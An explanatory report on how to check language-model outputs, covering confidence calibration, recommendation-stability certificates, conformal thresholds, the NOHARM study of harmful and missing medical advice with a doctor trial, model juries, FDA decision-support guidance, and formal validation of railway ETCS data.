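Guessing at random among four options with a stated confidence of 25% gives a Brier score of 0.1875, and lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer (0.105), while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. Five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing. Higher accuracy also improves the Brier score, so a low score doesn't by itself show that a model's confidence is lower when it is wrong.

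### Whether reasoning helps

Models that reason before answering are usually better calibrated than similar models that don't. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six open reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on six sets of questions, and the reasoning model was better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. On one set of general-knowledge questions, ECE fell from 0.084 for GLM-4 to 0.029 for its reasoning version. On another, it fell only from 0.246 to 0.209, which is still poor.

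More reasoning does not always make a model's confidence more reliable. In ConfidenceBench, GPT-5 had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at standard effort and 0.121 at high effort. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that o3-mini became more overconfident with greater effort, while Claude's overconfidence stayed about the same. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) found that longer reasoning increased overconfidence about climate science statements, although reasoning models still had the best results on its test. The evidence is consistent with some reasoning helping a lot and further reasoning helping little or not at all, but most of it comes from models more than a year old.

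Reasoning also changes which signal to use. In tests of models that read images, *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found that reasoning usually made token probabilities less well calibrated but improved sampling agreement in all 16 comparisons.

### One hundred choices without an answer key

Measuring calibration requires knowing which answers are right, but whether college students should buy a laptop or a tablet has no answer key. In *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (September 2026), Vardi and Sedoc instead test how far a recommendation holds when the question changes. They call this property *epistemic warrant*, a term adapted from philosophy.

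They took 22 everyday and professional topics from public chatbot logs and wrote 100 questions, each with two options. The model answers once, and the software then runs four tests:

| Test | Change to the question | Queries per question |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | None | 10 |
| T1 | Same decision in other words, for example with the options swapped | 4.2 on average |
| T2 | A narrower case, such as engineering students | 8 |
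| T3 | A broader or neighbouring case, such as high-school students | 8 |

Under T0 and T1, the model should keep the same preference, so its answer should reverse if the reworded question asks which option is *worse*. Under T2 and T3, a change of preference may be sensible. For example, if the model recommends a tablet for college students but a laptop for engineers, someone needs to find out what the student is studying.

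The software issues a *reliance certificate* that lists the queries and reversals for each test. A single reversal under T0 or T1 means No Warrant. A recommendation that passes those tests but reverses under T2 gets Conditional Warrant, one that reverses only under T3 gets Basic Warrant, and one that never reverses gets Strong Warrant. Each certificate takes about 30 extra queries, not counting those needed to write the variations.

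To test whether the categories are meaningful, Vardi and Sedoc had 63 people answer the same questions, so that each question got 20 to 22 answers. They expected people to agree more on questions where the recommendation holds in many contexts, because people imagine different contexts when they answer. The last column gives the correlation between warrant and human agreement, where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect one.

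| Model | No Warrant | Conditional | Basic | Strong | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 26 | 13 | 36 | 0.411 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 25 | 14 | 31 | 0.497 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 39 | 17 | 12 | 32 | 0.585 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43 | 20 | 11 | 26 | 0.557 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 47 | 17 | 9 | 27 | 0.520 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 78 | 8 | 5 | 9 | 0.369 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81 | 3 | 1 | 15 | 0.145 |

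The correlation is significant for every model except Llama-3.1-8B. For the strongest GPT and Claude models, human agreement had no significant relationship with how often the answer changed when the question was repeated (T0), but it did with how often the answer changed when the question was reworded (T1). A developer who uses sampling agreement with a strong model should therefore at least swap the options between samples.

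High stated confidence sometimes came with an unstable answer. When asked whether it is better for a musician to sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat one, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-5.4-mini both reported 100% confidence but changed their answers when asked again. On whether Spanish or Russian is more useful to learn, Claude Haiku 4.5 reported 45% confidence but never changed its preference. With two options, a model that is 45% sure of one should choose the other, so this number can't be a probability in the usual sense.

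For the best models, the certificate added little to the confidence the model stated when asked. Stated confidence alone explained 20% of the variation in human agreement for GPT-5.6 Sol, and adding the certificate raised this to 23%, a gain that could be due to chance. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figure rose from 31% to 35%. Llama-3.3-70B gained much more, from 16% to 35%. With a strong model, the better reason to run the extra queries is probably that T2 identifies the details that change the advice, which a confidence score can't do.

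### Stable answers can be wrong

If a model changes its answer when someone swaps the options, its first answer was at least partly arbitrary. This is useful to know even when nobody can say which option is right. Vardi and Sedoc point out that such a change isn't always a defect, since the two options may be about equally good.

But the rule is strict. A model that gives the same answer 95% of the time has only a 60% chance of repeating it ten times in a row ($0.95^{10}$), so T0 alone would give No Warrant to 40% of such recommendations. The certificate includes the number of reversals, so a developer could treat one reversal in ten differently from five.

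A Strong Warrant can also be wrong. A model with a fixed bias or a gap in its knowledge will repeat its mistake under every wording, and Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge that a "stubborn" model could get a Strong Warrant every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that the errors models repeat across samples stay as common, or become more common, as models get larger.

Human agreement can't rule this out, because it doesn't measure correctness. One question was whether coal or solar has the greater environmental impact for the same amount of energy. The answer is fairly clearly coal, but the reported agreement score corresponds to a 14 to 8 split.

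Another test in the same study was more reassuring. It had 40 questions, and experts chose a preferred option for 30 of them in advance. Whenever a model's answer to one of those 30 got more than No Warrant, it matched the experts' choice. The experts could settle these questions beforehand, so the result may not hold for harder decisions.

The metformin patient shows two ways the method can fail. Asked whether to raise or keep the dose for someone with type 2 diabetes and an HbA1c of 8.2%, a good model would probably answer "raise" under every rewording. If one of the eight narrower cases includes poor kidney function, the answer should change, and the certificate will include a kidney check for the doctor. If none of them does, the certificate will leave that check out. For this reason, Vardi and Sedoc suggest that organisations add their own variations. The method also compares only two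 options, and with an eGFR of 27, both raising and keeping the dose are wrong.

### Choosing a threshold from labelled cases

A developer can choose a threshold by counting past errors instead of taking the model's numbers at face value. The clinic's 500 labelled records might give this table:

| Accept at or above | Accepted | Wrong | Error rate | Sent to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 500 | 119 | 23.8% | 0 |
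| 0.90 | 200 | 44 | 22.0% | 300 |
| 0.95 | 120 | 15 | 12.5% | 380 |
| 0.98 | 60 | 3 | 5.0% | 440 |

If the clinic can tolerate an error rate of 10%, only the last row qualifies, and doctors still have to read 88% of the records. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the smallest share of records that any method would have to withhold, where $\mu$ is the error rate with no threshold and $\alpha$ is the target:

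$$\frac{\mu - \alpha}{1 - \alpha} = \frac{0.238 - 0.10}{1 - 0.10} \approx 15\%$$

If the confidence score ranked records perfectly, the clinic's doctors would have to review only 77 records, all of them wrong. Because it ranks them poorly, they would have to review 440.

Even the last row is less certain than it looks. Three errors in 60 is 5%, but a true error rate as high as 12% could plausibly produce so few (this is the 95% upper bound). With no errors in $n$ independent cases, the upper bound $p$ solves

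$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

For 100 accepted cases with no errors, $p$ is still about 3%. The clinic would need about 300 error-free cases to show that the error rate is below 1%.

Records are often not independent, which raises the upper bound. Gurram (2026), in *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, studied 13,859 values that Claude Sonnet 5 had extracted from 800 receipts. Only 49% were correct, but the model's stated confidence ranked a correct value above a wrong one 84.5% of the time. Errors clustered within receipts, so the labelled values carried only about as much information as half as many independent ones. If the clinic's cases clustered to the same extent, 100 error-free cases would count as 50, and the upper bound would be nearly 6%. The same caution applies to a clinic whose 500 records came from 40 patients.

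Gurram also combined several signals into one score. When he fitted the score and chose its threshold on the same values, the system accepted 41.6% of new values with an error rate of 12.7%, above the 10% target. When he used separate data for the two steps, it accepted 26.6% with an error rate of 9.2%. Likewise, the clinic should not use the same 500 records to pick the 0.98 threshold and to report its 5% error rate.

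Labels are harder to get for advice than for receipts. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) uses doctors' corrections as labels. Its system groups changes in patients' drug regimens by type and bases its confidence in a decision on how often doctors have overturned similar ones. Confidence stays low for rare types until doctors have reviewed enough of them. A threshold based on these labels controls how often doctors would disagree with the model, which is not quite the same as how often the model is wrong.

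### What conformal methods guarantee

*Conformal methods* turn this kind of threshold choice into a mathematical guarantee. One simple version picks the lowest threshold $t$ that satisfies

$$\frac{1 + \text{errors among labelled cases scoring at least } t}{1 + \text{labelled cases scoring at least } t} \le \alpha$$

For the clinic's 0.98 threshold, this is 4/61, or 6.6%, which meets the 10% target. At 0.95, it is 16/121, or 13.2%, which doesn't. The guarantee holds even if the model's confidence isn't calibrated, but it assumes that the labelled and new cases are *exchangeable*, meaning roughly that they are so alike that shuffling them together would make no difference.

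This guarantee holds on average, so the error rate at a particular clinic can still exceed the target. With his best score, Gurram accepted 31.8% of the receipt values at an average error rate of 9.6%, but the rate exceeded 10% in 47.5% of the random splits of the data. Stricter versions of the guarantee limit the chance of exceeding the target, but the only one whose assumptions fitted clustered receipts accepted just 6.0% of the values.

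The average error rate can also hide a much higher rate in one group of patients. If 90% of the accepted records have a 4% error rate and the other 10%, all for patients with kidney disease, have a 40% error rate, the overall rate is 7.6% and the system meets its 10% target. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) sets a separate threshold for each group, which protects the patients with kidney disease but sends more records to people for review.

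The guarantee no longer applies when new cases stop resembling the labelled ones. Kotte chose thresholds on one dataset and used them on another. In 14 of the 16 transfers where the error rate without a threshold was above the target, the error rate among accepted answers was also above it. A new model version, a new clinic or a change in the drug label could have a similar effect. Detecting the problem requires new labels, but a clinic that reviews only low-confidence records gets none for the records it accepts, so doctors would also need to check a random sample of those.

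## Dangerous and missing advice in medical consultations: the NOHARM study

Counting the errors above a confidence threshold gives every wrong recommendation the same weight, although one might lead to a needless blood test and another might kill the patient. The count also excludes anything the model failed to recommend, and a plan made up entirely of sensible steps can still omit the one the patient needs most.

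*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) measured errors of commission and omission and graded them by how badly they could hurt the patient. (A different team, also cited as Wu and colleagues, built SourceCheckup.) The 2026 revision focuses on 20 recent language models and four clinical retrieval tools, which search medical articles or guidelines before answering.

### From 100 consultations to 1,100 tasks

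A family doctor who is unsure about a patient can send a specialist a written question, and the specialist replies after reading the patient's chart. The researchers started with 4,356 of these electronic consultations from Stanford Health Care. Three doctors read random samples from ten specialties and picked 149 cases with enough detail and clinical importance. They then changed details such as ages and lab values so nobody could identify the patients.

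Specialists reviewed the cases and the recommended answers, and in 61% of cases they adjusted the answer or added missing information. The final set has ten cases from each specialty, all approved by every specialist who reviewed them.

For each of the 100 cases, a language model suggested 20 changes to the description, such as an extra item of medical history, and specialists chose ten that shouldn't affect the advice. With the original, each case has 11 versions, which makes 1,100 tasks. A system that gets one version of a case wrong is likely to get the others wrong too. *A new medical AI study found the same flaw* (Lazarus, 2026) mistakenly describes all 1,100 tasks as real clinical cases.

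To grade the answers, the researchers needed a list of things a doctor might do in each case. They asked eight language models for good and bad suggestions and got 17,278. A doctor, helped by two models, merged the near-duplicates into 4,249 possible actions, about 42 per case. Three doctors then rated each action without seeing one another's ratings.

### From a rating to an error

The doctors used a scale from 1 to 9, based on whether the expected benefit of an action outweighs the expected harm.

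| Rating | Judgement | What counts as an error | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | appropriate | leaving it out | severe |
| 8 | appropriate | leaving it out | moderate |
| 7 | appropriate | leaving it out | mild |
| 4–6 | uncertain | neither | – |
| 3 | inappropriate | recommending it | mild |
| 2 | inappropriate | recommending it | moderate |
| 1 | inappropriate | recommending it | severe |

An error counts as severe only if all three doctors rated it severe. If they didn't, it drops one level.

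The main score is a version of F1 that weights mild errors at 1, moderate errors at 8 and severe errors at 24. Recall is the weighted share of appropriate actions that the plan includes. Precision is the weighted share of the plan's actions that are appropriate.

The paper's simplified example is an uncomplicated urinary tract infection. Suppose a model recommends the antibiotic nitrofurantoin for five days, a urine test and a CT scan. The ratings here are invented:

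| Possible action | Ratings | Weight | In the plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrofurantoin for five days | 9, 9, 9 | 24 | yes |
| Tell her to return if she develops a fever or back pain | 9, 9, 8 | 8 | no |
| Urine test | 7, 7, 7 | 1 | yes |
| CT scan | 3, 3, 3 | 1 | yes |
| Opioid for the pain | 2, 2, 2 | 8 | no |

The plan makes a mild error of commission (the scan) and a moderate error of omission (the missing warning). The omission would have been severe if the third doctor had also given it a 9. The scores are:

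$$\text{precision} = \frac{24+1}{24+1+1} = 96\%, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{24+1}{24+8+1} = 76\%$$

Precision and recall combine to an F1 of 0.85. If the plan had the right antibiotic but the wrong number of days, it would get half credit for that action, and recall would fall to 39%. If it left out the antibiotic, recall would be 3% and the case would count as having potential for severe harm.

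Wu and colleagues chose the weights because they gave a stable ranking of the systems, so the weights don't show that doctors consider one severe error as bad as 24 mild ones. The share of cases with a severe error is easier to interpret because it doesn't use the weights.

### How often the advice could cause severe harm

Depending on the system, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases had potential for severe harm. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, and omissions made up a larger share in the weaker systems. The four clinical tools had the lowest error rates, with no clear differences among them.

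The researchers also scored a plan that recommends nothing, which had potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. Such a plan can only err by omission, so 37% of cases had at least one action that all three doctors considered severely harmful to omit. Severe omissions were possible only in these cases. If every severe error were an omission, the worst system's 24.6% would mean it failed in two thirds of them, and the best system's 2.9% would mean it failed in about 8%. The true failure rates are probably a little lower, because some of the severe errors were commissions.

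Doing better than taking no action is a weak test, because a family doctor waiting for a specialist's reply would usually do something. The same team's trial with doctors gives a fairer comparison.

Errors of commission can also be hard to recognise. In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to nivolumab, a cancer immunotherapy, but wanted to continue taking it. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose, and the grader found no errors in its plan. Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended giving the dose with extra medicines beforehand, a slower infusion and checks every 15 minutes. These precautions make the plan look careful, but giving the drug at all is dangerous.

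Every model also scored lower when the cases were altered in ways that shouldn't matter, although the clinical tools' scores fell less than the general models'. Instructions to be complete raised the general models' scores, so they probably omitted some things because nobody had asked for a full plan. The same instructions lowered the clinical tools' scores, perhaps because their developers had already tuned them for this kind of question.

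### How far to trust the harm rates

No patient received any of this advice. The study measures what could happen if someone followed a plan exactly and added nothing to it, and Wu and colleagues warn that the rates are not rates of harm in real clinics. The cases were outpatient problems that had puzzled a family doctor, so the results may not apply to simple visits or hospital stays. The raters had worked mostly in academic hospitals, where doctors may order more tests than elsewhere.

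The grading is also strict, often counting an omission when a plan implies an action without stating it. A plan that says "treat as an uncomplicated urinary infection" could lose credit for the antibiotic, although any doctor would prescribe one. This may be unfair if a doctor will read the plan and can fill the gap, but it is reasonable if software turns the plan into orders, because the software would leave out the antibiotic.

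Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a model might reasonably leave to the doctor who asked the question. Excluding any one category of action had little effect on the ranking of the systems, but the absolute rates are less reliable than the ranking.

The list of actions could also miss errors. An action that none of the eight models suggested is unlikely to be on it, so omitting that action is unlikely to lower a system's score. A dangerous recommendation that isn't on the list doesn't lower the score either, because precision counts only recommendations that match a listed action. This may be one reason omissions outnumber commissions so heavily. The models were asked for bad suggestions as well as good ones, but a list of 42 actions can't cover all the ways to give bad advice.

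The doctors' agreement was high, with ratings falling within a three-point range for 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate actions. But this definition counts ratings of 7, 8 and 9 as agreement, even though they stand for mild, moderate and severe harm, with weights of 1, 8 and 24. Requiring three identical votes for a severe error keeps this disagreement out of the headline rates, but probably misses some severe errors.

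To grade each plan, the language model Gemini 3 Flash extracted the actions and matched them to the list, and Gemini 3.5 Flash corrected its work. On 1,410 labels, the grader's agreement with the doctors was 0.804 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The doctors' agreement with one another was 0.784. This comparison does not measure the grader against a consensus, which favoured the model in the comparisons for SourceCheckup and VeriFact.

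The kappa measures agreement only on whether a plan contains a listed action, not on whether the action deserved its rating. The grader and the doctors could also share a strict reading of what counts as stated. Replacing the second Gemini model with Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave nearly the same agreement (0.816), so the choice of reviewing model seems to matter little here.

According to Lazarus, Doximity's assistant for doctors came first in the July ranking, and Daniel Nadler, the chief executive of its rival OpenEvidence, attacked the study. He objected that it hadn't been peer-reviewed and that a rigorous method would not let "AIs with perfect memories" ask for re-tests. According to the paper, the maker of one unnamed product did request a repeat because it had been updating its system during a manual test. That test was exploratory, and both results are in the paper.

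Wu and colleagues published 30% of the cases and kept the rest private so that they could check for memorised answers. Two models that they trained or prompted with the public cases did almost perfectly on those and clearly worse on the private ones. None of the systems being evaluated showed that pattern, which is good evidence that none had memorised the published cases. The comparison wouldn't detect a product that had stored the private questions during its first test, which is closer to Nadler's complaint. For the automated tests, the researchers asked the makers of the clinical tools not to retain any data.

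### What a check for omissions needs

A validator that checked the plan for the urinary infection line by line would, like VeriFact, miss the omitted warning, because the plan has no sentence about fever or back pain to check. A judge asked whether anything is missing needs some standard for what a complete plan contains, and the most direct way to provide one is a checklist. NOHARM's lists are thorough, but each took about 127 ratings by doctors and applies to one case, so a hospital couldn't make one for every new patient. It could write shorter lists for common situations. For example, every plan for a urinary infection might have to include a treatment and a warning about when to return, or give a reason for leaving either out. These lists will miss whatever is unusual about the patient, which is often why the doctor asked for advice.

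Guidelines cover far more conditions, and a model can extract the recommended actions from one and compare them with the plan. But the validator has to pick the right guideline. If it picks one based on a wrong diagnosis from the first model, it will pass a complete plan for the wrong disease. The comparison also has to allow for patients with several illnesses, because the guidelines for those illnesses may conflict.

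A third source is an independent plan, written for the same case by another model or a doctor who hasn't seen the first plan. Software then lists the actions that appear in only one of the two. Suppose each planner omits a particular necessary action 20% of the time. If their omissions are independent, both will miss it only 4% of the time, but if they always omit it in the same cases, that figure stays at 20%.

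Merging the two plans automatically would add the second planner's mistakes as well as its useful ideas, so a person or a system has to decide which differences matter.

### A second model as reviewer

Wu and colleagues tested three ways of using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to improve a plan. In self-review, a model revises its own answer. In a chain, a second model revises the first one's answer. In an ensemble, several models answer separately and another combines their plans. Each reviewer received all of the earlier models' inputs and outputs.

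Some combinations of models did worse than the best model alone. The gains depended on having a strong model last, probably because the last model determines what stays in the plan. A weak one can delete a necessary action that a better model had included, or add a harmful one.

Using models from different developers also helped. With the same final reviewer and number of models, scores were 2.6 percentage points higher on average when the reviewer checked another model's answer than when it checked its own. The researchers suggest that models from different developers make partly different mistakes, so one can catch what another missed. The gain is fairly small, and the choice of final model mattered more.

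This is a reason for a hospital not to let a cheap model rewrite an expensive model's advice when checking it. A weaker model might still be useful for listing possible omissions, as long as a stronger model or a doctor decides what to do about them. The study measured complete revised plans, so it doesn't show how well that arrangement would work.

An ensemble is similar to the independent plan described above. In a chain, the reviewer sees the first answer before assessing the case, so it may focus on correcting what is written. The revised plan has to go through the other checks again, as it does after a repair pass.

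### A jury without an answer list

*No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes a system that can score any answer because it needs no list of correct actions, whereas NOHARM can grade plans only for its own cases.

Ministral-14B, a fairly small model, answered 3,000 questions from three standard sets. Five small and medium-sized models then each scored every answer from 0 to 1 on seven kinds of harm, including wrong or incomplete information, unfair treatment of a group, needless anxiety and unnecessary cost. The software took the median of the five scores for each kind of harm and marked the answer as critical if any median reached 0.4.

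| Question set | Answers scored | Marked critical |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US licensing exam style) | 902 | 13.4% |
| MedMCQA (Indian entrance exams) | 947 | 9.0% |
| PubMedQA (research questions) | 1,000 | 2.9% |

These figures can't be compared with NOHARM's 2.9% to 24.6%. The questions are different, and only one model answered them. The ratings also differ, since "critical" means that most jurors saw a problem, while "severe" means that three doctors unanimously rated a specific action.

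Using the median prevents one outlying juror from determining the score. Gemma3-27B, for example, gave social harm scores averaging about twice the jury's, while Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a model built for programming, gave unusually low scores for informational harm. But the median also overrides a minority that is right. If the scores for informational harm are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9, the median is 0.2 and the answer passes. This seems particularly likely to happen with omissions, because a juror that doesn't identify the missing action will give the answer a low harm score.

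Ministral-14B was also a juror, so it helped judge its own answers. According to the paper, it was one of the two jurors whose score most often became the median. A juror from outside the system would have been better, given what NOHARM found about self-review.

The two projects also treat empty answers differently. Ministral-14B returned nothing for 151 of the questions, and Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa excluded those cases because there was no text to score. Under NOHARM's rules, an empty plan counts as omitting every necessary action. A hospital that adopted a jury would need a separate rule for empty answers, or its measured harm rate could fall when the model failed to respond.

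### What doctors do with the advice

A common answer to all these problems is that a doctor will read the advice before anything happens. Wu and colleagues tested how much doctors gain from an assistant in a randomised study of 101 American generalists, mostly in internal, family and emergency medicine. Each doctor wrote plans for six of the NOHARM cases, two under each of three conditions:

- ordinary internet searches and reference works, with no AI tools
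- a chat window with GPT-5.4
- any resource, including other AI products.

Each doctor worked under all three conditions, so the comparison doesn't depend on one group having better doctors. The same grader scored the 606 plans against the same lists of actions.

Doctors scored modestly higher in both conditions that allowed AI, but still below many AI systems working alone. They messaged the GPT-5.4 assistant for 222 of the 404 plans they wrote when AI was allowed. Conversations averaged 1.8 exchanges, and doctors who sent more messages did no better.

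The gap was larger between doctors who actually used AI and those who didn't, but this comparison is weaker evidence because the doctors chose whether to use it. Those who did may have been more skilled or had cases where the assistant was more helpful.

When the researchers compared the conversations with the finished plans, they found that the doctors had left out many appropriate suggestions from GPT-5.4. Plans combining each doctor's own actions with everything the assistant had suggested would have scored higher than either the doctors or the assistant, so the doctors had also thought of useful actions that the assistant had not suggested.

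This doesn't mean doctors should accept every suggestion. The scoring ignores financial cost and gives uncertain actions little weight, so a long plan full of marginal tests loses few points. Some of the missing actions may also have been ones the doctors would have taken but didn't write down. Still, the result is a problem for any system that relies on a doctor to catch omissions, because in these cases the doctors left out actions that were already on the screen.

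The doctors in the trial wrote their own plans, so the trial also didn't test the most common form of human review, in which a doctor approves or rejects a finished recommendation. Approving someone else's plan is probably less work, and may make omissions harder to notice, since the doctor has no plan of her own to compare it with.

Interviews with trainee doctors suggest that reviewers need knowledge of their own to catch errors in AI output. For *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 doctors training as general practitioners in Germany, 15 of whom used AI at least several times a week. Most insisted that the decision remained theirs, and their usual check was to compare the output with guidelines or other established sources. But one pointed out that to notice an error, "I have to have a certain amount of knowledge". Another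 thought that general practitioners, who often work alone, would be more tempted to accept an answer "when you don't know it yourself". Three said that AI had strongly influenced them or come close to doing so.

Family doctors are most likely to ask a model about the subjects they know least, where they are also least able to check the answer. Guidelines help only if the doctor suspects a particular error and looks it up. A relevant specialist would be better at checking the answer, but family doctors often consult the model because no specialist is available.

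Several of the trainees partly avoided this by working out their own diagnosis before asking the model what they had missed. Some of the American and Dutch doctors in *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care* used models in the same way. This produces two independent plans to compare. A hospital could build the same order into its software by asking the doctor for a short plan before showing the model's. That would take more of the doctor's time, so it may be worth doing only for high-risk decisions.

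### What the FDA guidance asks for

American law excludes some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. The FDA's final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026), explains the four criteria for this exclusion. The fourth is that the software must be intended to let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations. The criteria are law, but the FDA's advice on meeting them isn't binding, and developers can use other methods.

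The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling identify the medical information the software needs and explain in plain language how the developers built and tested the algorithm. The output should show the relevant facts about the patient and note any missing, corrupted or unexpected data. The inputs behind a recommendation should include all material information. The metformin record fails this standard because it leaves out the kidney result.

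Software for urgent decisions generally can't meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the reasons. The guidance also warns of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. It can lead a doctor to follow bad advice, or to do nothing because the software didn't prompt her to act.

Showing the reasons for a recommendation does little about the danger of missing advice. The FDA's advice about missing data comes closest to helping, because a note that the chart has no recent kidney test could make a doctor think of an action that the plan omits. The fourth criterion requires software designed to make review possible, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular doctor will review anything. The trial suggests that developers should test whether real users do, and the FDA says such testing may sometimes be necessary.

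Lazarus reports that states passed more than a dozen laws on AI in healthcare in 2026, and that most of them require a person to sign off before an AI-assisted decision reaches a patient. As with a signed hospital summary, the signature doesn't show how carefully anyone checked.

In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on a discussion paper about medical devices that use generative AI, which includes language models. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the paper isn't guidance and doesn't commit the agency to anything. In the paper, the FDA proposes judging a device's risk by how independently it acts and what could happen if someone relied on a wrong output. Developers would first test a device's knowledge and safety on benchmarks, then confirm its performance in real or realistic clinical conditions. The FDA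 also asks how to weigh sending too many patients for urgent care, an error of commission, against sending too few, an error of omission.

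## Checking proposed actions: railway data and software packages

When a model proposes a database change or a command that installs software, a program may carry it out within seconds, whereas a doctor who reads a model's plan can still ignore it. These proposals therefore have to be checked before they reach the program that runs them. They are precise enough for a program to test against written rules, which makes them easier to check than medical advice in that respect.

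### A rule for track beacons

The European Train Control System (ETCS) gives trains limits on how far and how fast they may go. Some of this information comes from *balises*, track beacons that send short messages to passing trains. Every new line needs data on balise positions, gradients and speed limits, and a wrong value can end up in a train's instructions. In 2019, a French high-speed train running under ETCS went through a turnout at 165 km/h where the limit was 100 km/h. The accident investigators recommended using verification, testing and formal-proof tools when assessing how ETCS data is validated.

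Lecomte and Germain (2026), in *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language*, describe work at their company, CLEARSY, with a *solver*, a program that tests whether data satisfies rules written in mathematical notation. One rule requires balises in the same group to be at least 5 metres apart. In ordinary notation, it is roughly:

$$\text{group}(a)=\text{group}(b)\,\wedge\,\text{edge}(a)=\text{edge}(b)\,\wedge\,\text{pos}(a)<\text{pos}(b)\;\Rightarrow\;\text{pos}(b)-\text{pos}(a)\ge 500$$

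This has to hold for every pair of balises $a$ and $b$. An edge is a section of track between two points on the network map, and pos is the distance from the start of that edge. The solver multiplies distances by 100, so 5 metres becomes 500.

Suppose a group has balises at 120.00 and 126.00 metres, and a model proposes moving the second to 124.20 metres. The solver compares the positions in centimetres, 12,000 and 12,420, and reports that the pair fails the rule because the difference is only 420. Moving the second balise to 125.00 metres would pass, because the difference would be exactly 500. The rule takes about seven seconds to run on a demonstration database.

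Lecomte and Germain propose building this test into an assistant for signalling engineers. An engineer asks in plain language for a change, such as a new gradient on one route. The model reads the database and proposes a specific edit, and the solver tests the affected rules. The software commits the edit only if the rules hold and the engineer confirms it. A log records each proposal with the solver's result.

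### What CLEARSY has built

The assistant is still at the design stage. CLEARSY has a working solver, a converter from a train simulator's database to the solver's format, and a set of rules that Claude drafted and people are reviewing.

The rules start from a catalogue of 147 requirements in four ETCS specifications. The converter's output is enough to check fewer than a third of them:

| Type of rule | Rules | Can the solver check them? |
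|---|---|---|
| Track geometry | 43 | yes |
| Content of balise messages | 45 | no, needs fuller decoding |
| Behaviour of equipment on the train | 30 | no, needs a simulated train |
| Operating procedures | 19 | no, not in the track data |
| Encoding | 10 | no, needs bit-level checks |

So far, the team has formalised 22 of the 43, or 15% of the catalogue. It has also added 60 rules of its own, mostly about internal consistency, for a total of 82.

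The main test ran 42 of these rules on a dataset with deliberate errors. 28 held, seven failed and seven had nothing to check. Each failure matched a planted error, which is good evidence that those seven rules work, but it doesn't show how many unplanned errors the full set would miss. The team also ran three rules on a more realistic database, and all three held.

Reporting "nothing to check" separately from a pass is a good idea that other validators could copy. Logically, "every loop is short enough" is true of a railway with no loops, so a simpler program would report a pass. VERITYGATE wrongly reported a pass in this way when a model left its declarations empty.

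Lecomte and Germain document one case in which the tools stopped a bad output from the model. Claude wrote a correctly formatted simulator scenario, but the simulator rejected it because it lacked two digital fingerprints. The simulator would also have rejected a safe scenario without the fingerprints, so the case provides little evidence about whether the rules would stop a dangerous one.

### What a passed rule guarantees

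If the solver works correctly, a pass means that every relevant item in the data satisfies the rule as written. This is far stronger evidence than an LLM judge's opinion, and it covers every pair of balises rather than a sample. A pass does not rule out three kinds of error.

The first is an error that no rule covers. The distance rule compares only balises on the same edge, and the team has not yet written the version that works across edges. If one balise is 2 metres before the end of an edge and another is 1 metre into the next edge, they are 3 metres apart, but the solver never compares them.

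A rule can also be wrong. Some early drafts of the distance rules omitted the scaling. With a limit of 5 instead of 500, the solver would correctly report that two balises 5 centimetres apart satisfy the rule as written. The version above has a subtler fault. It skips two balises recorded at the same position, because neither comes before the other. To find such mistakes, someone has to compare the rule with the specification or run it on data that should fail.

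That review matters more when a model drafts the rules. If Claude misread a clause both when writing a rule and when proposing an edit, the edit would pass. Lecomte and Germain plan to publish how many drafts the reviewers accepted, rejected or reworked.

Finally, the solver tests a copy of the data. The solver has a safety certification, but the converter that makes the copy does not, and the database can change after the copy is made. Suppose two balises are at 100 and 106 metres. One engineer's edit moves the first to 101, and another's moves the second to 105. Each edit passes when tested against the original data, where it leaves a gap of 5 metres. If the software commits both, the gap is 4 metres, a gap that neither test checked.

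Testing only the "affected" rules adds a similar risk, because an edit can break a rule about data it didn't change. For example, ETCS requires gradient data for the whole distance a train has permission to travel. Extending that distance by 200 metres can break the gradient rule without changing any gradient. The 42-rule test took about five minutes, so running every rule would be practical for many edits.

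### Translating text into logic

The railway data already consists of numbers and identifiers, so people only have to translate the rules, and they only do it once. Checking a chatbot's answer about a refund policy this way means translating the policy and then every answer. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks that does this.

An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, explain how it works. A language model first turns the policy document into variables and logical rules, which a person can inspect and correct. When a chatbot answers a question, three language models each translate the exchange into premises (the facts of the case) and a conclusion. If the translations don't agree, the service reports an ambiguity. Otherwise, a solver tests whether the conclusion follows:

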